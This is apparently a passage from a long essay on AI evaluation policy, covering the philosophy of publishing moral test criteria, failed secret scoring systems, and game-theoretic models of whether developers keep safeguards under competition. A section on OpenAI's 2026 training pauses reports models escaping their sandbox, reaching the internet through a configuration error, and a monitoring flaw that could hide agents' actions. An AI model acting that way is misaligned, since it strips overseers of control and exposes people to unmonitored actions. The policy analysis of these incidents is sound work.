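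Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about tests, but an indicator that decides which government receives aid, or which AI model a company may release, works much like a rule. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller similarly counted the publication of rules among the requirements for having a legal system at all. People cannot follow a rule they don't know about, and officials can apply a secret one differently to their friends.

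Not all philosophers accept the publicity condition. G. A. Cohen gave the example of a husband who says his back is too bad for the washing-up. Nobody can verify whether he is doing his fair share, but this is no reason to give up the principle that men and women should share housework. Defenders of publicity can reply that the condition matters less when a principle places only a small burden on people compared with the good it does. This seems right for washing-up, but a moral test that could stop a company from releasing its main product places a heavy burden on that company.

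*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) argues that the usual defences of publicity fail. Brad Hooker defends it in *Publicity in morality* (2010), on the view that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's conduct to others. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought secrecy could make an action right that would otherwise be wrong, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. An evaluator who followed Sidgwick might do some good, but outsiders could not tell such an evaluator from one with something to hide.

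In his test for political conduct, Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would catch nobody, but they can openly defend a policy of unannounced raids. Kant's test suggests that an evaluator can likewise hide its questions if it can openly defend hiding them. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost any secret can pass the test if someone describes the principle vaguely enough. An evaluator should therefore state exactly what it hides, for how long and why.

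Publishing a moral standard also lets people improve it. *Making the Ideal Real* draws on Kant to argue that openness about the principles we act on makes moral progress possible. If an evaluator secretly marked down every model that criticised its own government, outsiders would see only that some models had low moral scores, so they would have no chance to object to the rule.

### When secret scoring failed

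Courts have rejected some secret scoring systems in public services. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a formula that the software company SAS kept as a trade secret. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go to trial because a teacher could not tell a correct score from one caused by a data-entry mistake. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

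The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

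After the pandemic forced England to cancel exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. It initially published the principles behind the algorithm but not the details. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts to help, but withdrew because it thought a confidentiality agreement would stop them from commenting in public. When Ofqual published the full method on results day, critics quickly saw that it favoured small classes, which are more common in private schools. The algorithm lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days.

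In all three cases, the secrecy covered the reasoning that led from the evidence to the verdict. People object much less to secret exam questions, because candidates can study the syllabus and usually see the questions afterwards.

### Four compromises

An evaluator can combine openness and secrecy in several ways, and each of them leaves something for a developer to exploit.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What a developer can still exploit | Main cost to the developer |
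|---|---|---|---|
| Public principles, secret cases | The standard, but not how the cases apply it | Principles that the cases rarely test | It cannot see which answers failed |
| Delayed release | Everything, but only after the verdict | Patterns that last from one round to the next | An unfair case may come to light too late |
| A third party holds the test | Whatever the third party reports | Leaks | It has to give outsiders access to its model |
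| Random choice among published criteria | The whole list in advance | Anything not on the list | It must prepare for every criterion, and luck affects the result |

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues favour publishing a benchmark's design but keeping its content private. Their model is the SAT, whose publisher keeps live questions secret but explains what the test is meant to measure and releases studies of how well it predicts college grades.

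Secrecy is harder to maintain when testing AI. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, which can store it. A third party can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer then has to trust the third party with the model, one of the developer's most valuable secrets. The third party also has to be as independent as a good statistical office.

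Random choice among published criteria, as in Ederer and colleagues' coin toss, is the fairest of the four in one respect, because everyone can contest the whole list beforehand. But it works only on people who dislike risk. A developer who cares only about its average score will treat a random draw from ten published criteria exactly like a test that averages all ten, and will ignore anything not on the list.

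Another approach, which makes secrecy less necessary, is to give every model the same preparation for a benchmark before testing it. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this procedure, called tune-before-test. Developers then gain little from preparing their models on their own, and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. This is a good way to compare skills, but it is less useful for a moral indicator because users will use the model as the developer released it, without the extra preparation.

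### When people dispute the standard itself

The theory of hidden tasks assumes that $\mu$, the importance of each task to society, exists and that the evaluator learns it. For moral indicators, $\mu$ is much of what people disagree about. Suppose two groups have priorities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that differ by 0.4. Whatever the developer believes, the distances satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_1, \pi) + \mathrm{TV}(\mu_2, \pi) \ge \mathrm{TV}(\mu_1, \mu_2) = 0.4 ,$$

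so for at least one group the distance is 0.2 or more, and the published limit on its loss is no better than $0.8B$. Keeping the test secret does nothing to resolve this disagreement, and may prevent the losing group from noticing it.

This is also a problem for the split between public design and private content. Truong and colleagues count the answer key and the method of combining scores as content, so they would keep both secret. That does little harm in a maths test, because people agree on the right answers. But in a moral test, the answer key is the moral standard, and the method of combining scores determines how much cruelty to animals matters compared with dishonesty, so an evaluator who hid them would repeat Houston's mistake.

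Publishing the principles and keeping the test cases secret seems the best choice for an AI system, provided that the evaluator also publishes the weights, the reasoning behind the answers and plenty of worked examples. For example, a public principle might be that a model should not help an employer keep a worker's passport, and a secret case might be a conversation in which a user asks for a polite letter refusing to return one. A developer that trains its model on the principle is doing what the evaluator wants, as long as the model learns to apply it and not just recite it. Where moral traditions disagree about the answer to a case, the evaluator should leave it out of the total or publish a separate score for each tradition.

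Outsiders can partly check the hidden cases too. Reviewers from different traditions could each read a random sample in confidence. If 5% of 1,000 cases were biased, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, though a reviewer would still have to recognise the bias. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test before anyone takes it. Once the evaluator released the cases, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that it had not changed them after seeing the results.

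A developer whose model fails should be able to contest the result. The evaluator could name the principles the model violated and show the developer a few of the cases. With 1,000 possible cases, revealing 20 raises the leakage limit to about $0.08B$, which seems low enough to justify giving developers a fair appeal. The evaluator could release the rest a year later, once new cases have replaced them, so that anyone could check the grading.

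A developer's model could also fail through bad luck, even if it was good enough to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a model would handle 82% of all possible cases correctly. On a test of 200 secret cases, it would fail about 20% of the time. With 1,000 cases, it would fail only about 5% of the time, but the evaluator would have to write five times as many cases and would risk exposing all of them. Retesting models that narrowly fail, using fresh cases, would reduce the number of unlucky failures, provided that the evaluator combined the two results instead of counting the better one.

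For governments, publishing the criteria and choosing at random which ones to measure may work better than keeping them secret. The signs of forced labour are fairly well known, so hiding the list protects little, and a government has a strong claim to know what it must do to keep its aid. An outside body could publish ten signs, such as debts to an employer or confiscated passports, and each year randomly choose three to measure and where to measure them. Measuring three signs instead of ten would also save money. But the government would have no incentive to deal with abuses missing from the list, so the outside body would have to keep asking former victims what it had left out.

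## Whether safeguards survive competition between AI developers

Developers spend time or money when they write new secret cases, pay outside evaluators and discard models that fail. A developer whose rivals do none of this may decide that it has to stop too in order to keep up. Pessimists expect competition to eliminate any safeguard that takes a noticeable amount of time or money. Optimists reply that developers also compete for customers and staff, who may prefer a careful company.

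### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pessimists' worry as a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

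Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams start with the same $s$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and it would now win with a less safe AI, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss are equal when

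$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity ($e = 1$), two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60%. A higher $\mu$ also helps, because a team that wins mostly by skill gains little from skimping on safety.

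Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Public leaderboards might have the same effect, because they show every developer how close its rivals are. Publishing which safeguards each developer uses could have the opposite effect by making agreements easier to check, but the model doesn't cover this.

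### When dropping a safeguard pays

To see which costs matter, suppose two developers share a market worth 20, and a safeguard costs each of them 2. If only one drops the safeguard, it gets ahead and takes 4 from the other. Each developer that drops it also causes accidents and scandals that cost both developers 3 each.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
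| **A drops it** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both developers prefer 8 to 4, but each gains 3 by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does. Let $c$ now be the cost of the safeguard, $g$ the business a developer gains by dropping it alone, and $h$ the harm it does to itself. Dropping the safeguard pays if

$$c + g > h .$$

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the race as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind and then disputes it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that drops its safeguard to get 11 may soon get only 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if coming first brings a big enough advantage, competitors will race however large the shared catastrophe could be. In the table, by contrast, both developers would keep the safeguard if $h$ exceeded 6. Whether a developer keeps its safeguard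 depends largely on whether it believes its restraint would make a disaster less likely.

Moral indicators raise a further problem because most of the harm falls on others rather than on the developers. Suppose a model's callousness towards prisoners or animals lowers each developer's payoff by only 0.5 for every developer that drops the safeguard. If both drop it, each gets 9, which is better than the 8 from joint restraint. The two companies would then have no reason to want a common rule, even though the prisoners might want one.

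### Which safeguards are most exposed

*To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, separates the money a developer saves by ignoring safety from the speed it gains. This distinction helps explain why competition puts more pressure on some safeguards than on others.

| Safeguard | What the developer gives up | How often | Exposure to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a basket of indicators | Staff time | Once, with occasional updates | Low |
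| Held-out tests and human review | Reviewers' time, failed models and weeks of delay | For every model | Moderate, and high if rivals release sooner |
| Limited optimization | Points on the score being limited | For every model, as long as it is on sale | High if buyers compare that score |

A basket of indicators that cost $2 million to write and was used for 20 models would cost $100,000 per model, a small expense for a large developer. Held-out tests can cost far more, since a developer that discards every model that fails pays for several training runs to get one model. The delay may matter more than the money, because a developer that leads its nearest rival by three months loses about half that lead if it waits six weeks for test results.

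Limiting optimization costs hardly any money, and stopping training early even saves some. But it can lower the score buyers use to compare models, and buyers don't see that the developer held back. How much this matters depends on the score. Optimizing less for human ratings may make a model less popular, whereas optimizing less for a moral questionnaire that no customer reads has almost no effect on sales. That would change once someone started ranking developers by the questionnaire.

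### Anthropic's pause pledge

The clearest case of competition weakening a safeguard is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

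The old pledge was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Even so, the change is good evidence for the pessimists, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason for it.

The change also fits the comparison of burdens. Anthropic gave up an open-ended promise to stop, which could have put it behind its competitors, and took on duties that mainly require staff time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

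### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

A company under intense competition evidently can pause training, but OpenAI's September pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own AI agents found while trying to break out. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.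 OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Both pauses followed security failures that OpenAI could hardly ignore. In the payoff table, $h$ had become large and visible. The harm from a model that gives slightly callous advice to millions of people is less obvious than a security failure, so a bad result on a moral indicator would probably create much less pressure to stop.

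### Calls for a common pace

Employees of AI developers describe a problem much like the one in the race model. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 of them, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories also disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

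In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four largest American developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsements required no sacrifice from them. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) observed that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do alone was to let embedded evaluators watch it, while any slowdown depended on other companies or governments.

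That criticism became less accurate on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

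Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts how much this proves, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company decides for itself when the delay ends. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. But the newsletter accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of over a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also cites a larger sacrifice, Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

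Rivals don't seem to have waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), not a very reliable source, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A delay of fixed length also sacrifices more progress as development speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay sacrifices as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

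So a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage that its rivals avoid, at least when it chooses the terms and the disadvantage lasts weeks or months. These decisions were about security, misuse and loss of control, which threaten the developer as well as everyone else, and none concerned a moral progress indicator. They are therefore weak evidence that a developer would hold back a model because its moral judgement had failed to improve.

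### Whether safeguards can pay for themselves

A developer gains nothing by dropping a safeguard if customers or staff leave as a result. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of a responsible practice at the company. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top", but offers no figures.

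The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that job candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, so rivals could misjudge how much it matters to recruits. Still, GovAI reports that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's scaling policy, which also influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. These companies adopted the general framework, though, not necessarily its specific promises, and Anthropic has since removed the most demanding promise from its own policy.

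Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes, so the rise doesn't show whether investors valued the safeguard. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

A more convincing argument is that safeguards save time by preventing incidents. Suppose a safeguard delays each model by one week and lowers the chance of an incident that stops training for six weeks from 30% to 10%. It prevents an average of 1.2 weeks of lost training, which is more than the delay it adds, so a selfish developer should adopt it. OpenAI's two pauses show that such incidents happen, and the company has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nobody has published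 the probabilities needed to turn this example into an estimate.

An insurer could pass similar savings on. If a held-out test cut the chance of a $500 million claim from 4% to 2%, the expected payout would fall by $10 million, and so could the premium. This discount depends on someone being able to make a claim, so an insurer might reward tests for fraud or dangerous advice but has no reason to care whether a model considers the interests of farm animals.

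Some safeguards also lower the scores developers compete on. For example, the safety fixes in Anthropic's August study all came with lower scores for following instructions. If such losses persisted in commercial models, customers would notice them much sooner than better moral judgement.

### Rules, agreements, liability and contracts

Each developer in the payoff table gains 3 by dropping the safeguard, so any penalty above 3 would make keeping it the better choice. The penalty could be a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a government contract.

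The most direct remedy is a rule that binds all developers. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and he wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that waited that long alone could lose a three-month lead, but if all companies waited, their order would stay roughly the same. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay. A national law also would not bind foreign developers, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually only 6 to 12 months behind.

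David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. He has a point, since a $5 million moral evaluation is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A law could exempt small developers or have a public body pay for their tests. But with an exemption, a small model that people can download and modify may end up with few safeguards.

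Developers could also make a mutual commitment. Suppose they face the choice in the payoff table with every new model, and each responds to a broken agreement by dropping the safeguard for good. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, keeping the agreement pays when

$$\frac{8}{1-\delta} \ge 11 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{3}{7} \approx 43\% .$$

If a developer needs two rounds to notice that its rival has cheated, the required chance rises to about 65%. Agreements on outside tests are therefore easier to sustain than agreements to stop optimizing early, which a rival can break without being noticed. A developer that expects to win the race outright in the next round has little reason to keep either agreement.

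American competition law is another obstacle. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the essay and the public replies to it amounted to an illegal agreement to produce less. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing threat information lawful, but an agreement to slow innovation much harder to defend. By the same reasoning, developers could probably share a set of held-out moral tests, but a pact to limit optimization might look like a pact to sell worse models. Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption for safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and two former competition officials think that cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption.

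Liability works without an agreement, because it makes a careless developer pay for harm to others. But a victim has to prove that the model caused the harm. Someone who lost money by following a model's dishonest advice might be able to prove this, but if public attitudes towards foreigners gradually became harsher, it would be nearly impossible to trace the change to one company. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a different financial remedy, in which developers commit to sharing any enormous profits. This could make winning the race less important.

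Governments could also buy only models that an independent body has tested. This is simpler than regulating the whole industry, and it rewards careful developers even when their rivals are careless. But it works only if the contracts are worth more to a developer than the business it gains by skipping the tests. It also gives the purchasing department a lot of influence over what counts as a moral model.

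### When every developer has to meet the same indicator

A mandate could keep developers using a moral indicator but ruin its value as evidence. If a law required every model to score 80 on one questionnaire, every developer would have a reason to train its models for that questionnaire, and the models would tend to acquire the same blind spots.

Suppose five developers each use a different indicator, and each indicator has an independent 20% chance of missing a particular moral fault. On average, one model in five will have the fault, but the chance that all five have it is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. If all five developers use the same indicator, the average is still one in five, but the chance that every model has the fault rises to 20%. If that happened, users would have no better model to switch to, and comparing the models would not reveal the fault, just as comparing the indicators in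 a basket does not reveal an error they all share.

The mandate would also discourage restraint. Developers that had lost nothing by optimizing only mildly for the questionnaire would now have to reach the pass mark, and they might compete to exceed it if the regulator published the scores.

Requiring the safeguards by law would be safer than requiring a score. Each developer would have to submit its finished models to an independent body, which would choose unseen test cases, replace them regularly and publish its findings. Tests could differ partly between developers, with a small common section for comparison. Regulators could set pass marks only for tests of narrow, widely condemned conduct, such as helping an employer confiscate workers' passports. They would give no credit for results above the mark, so developers would have less reason to keep training for the test.

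Under this arrangement, a developer could take every test, publish a poor result and carry on as before, and its rivals could do the same without losing anything. Legislators would then be tempted to penalize low overall scores. That would turn the indicator back into a target and impose one moral standard on every model the public uses, which is close to the value lock-in that Qiu and colleagues feared.
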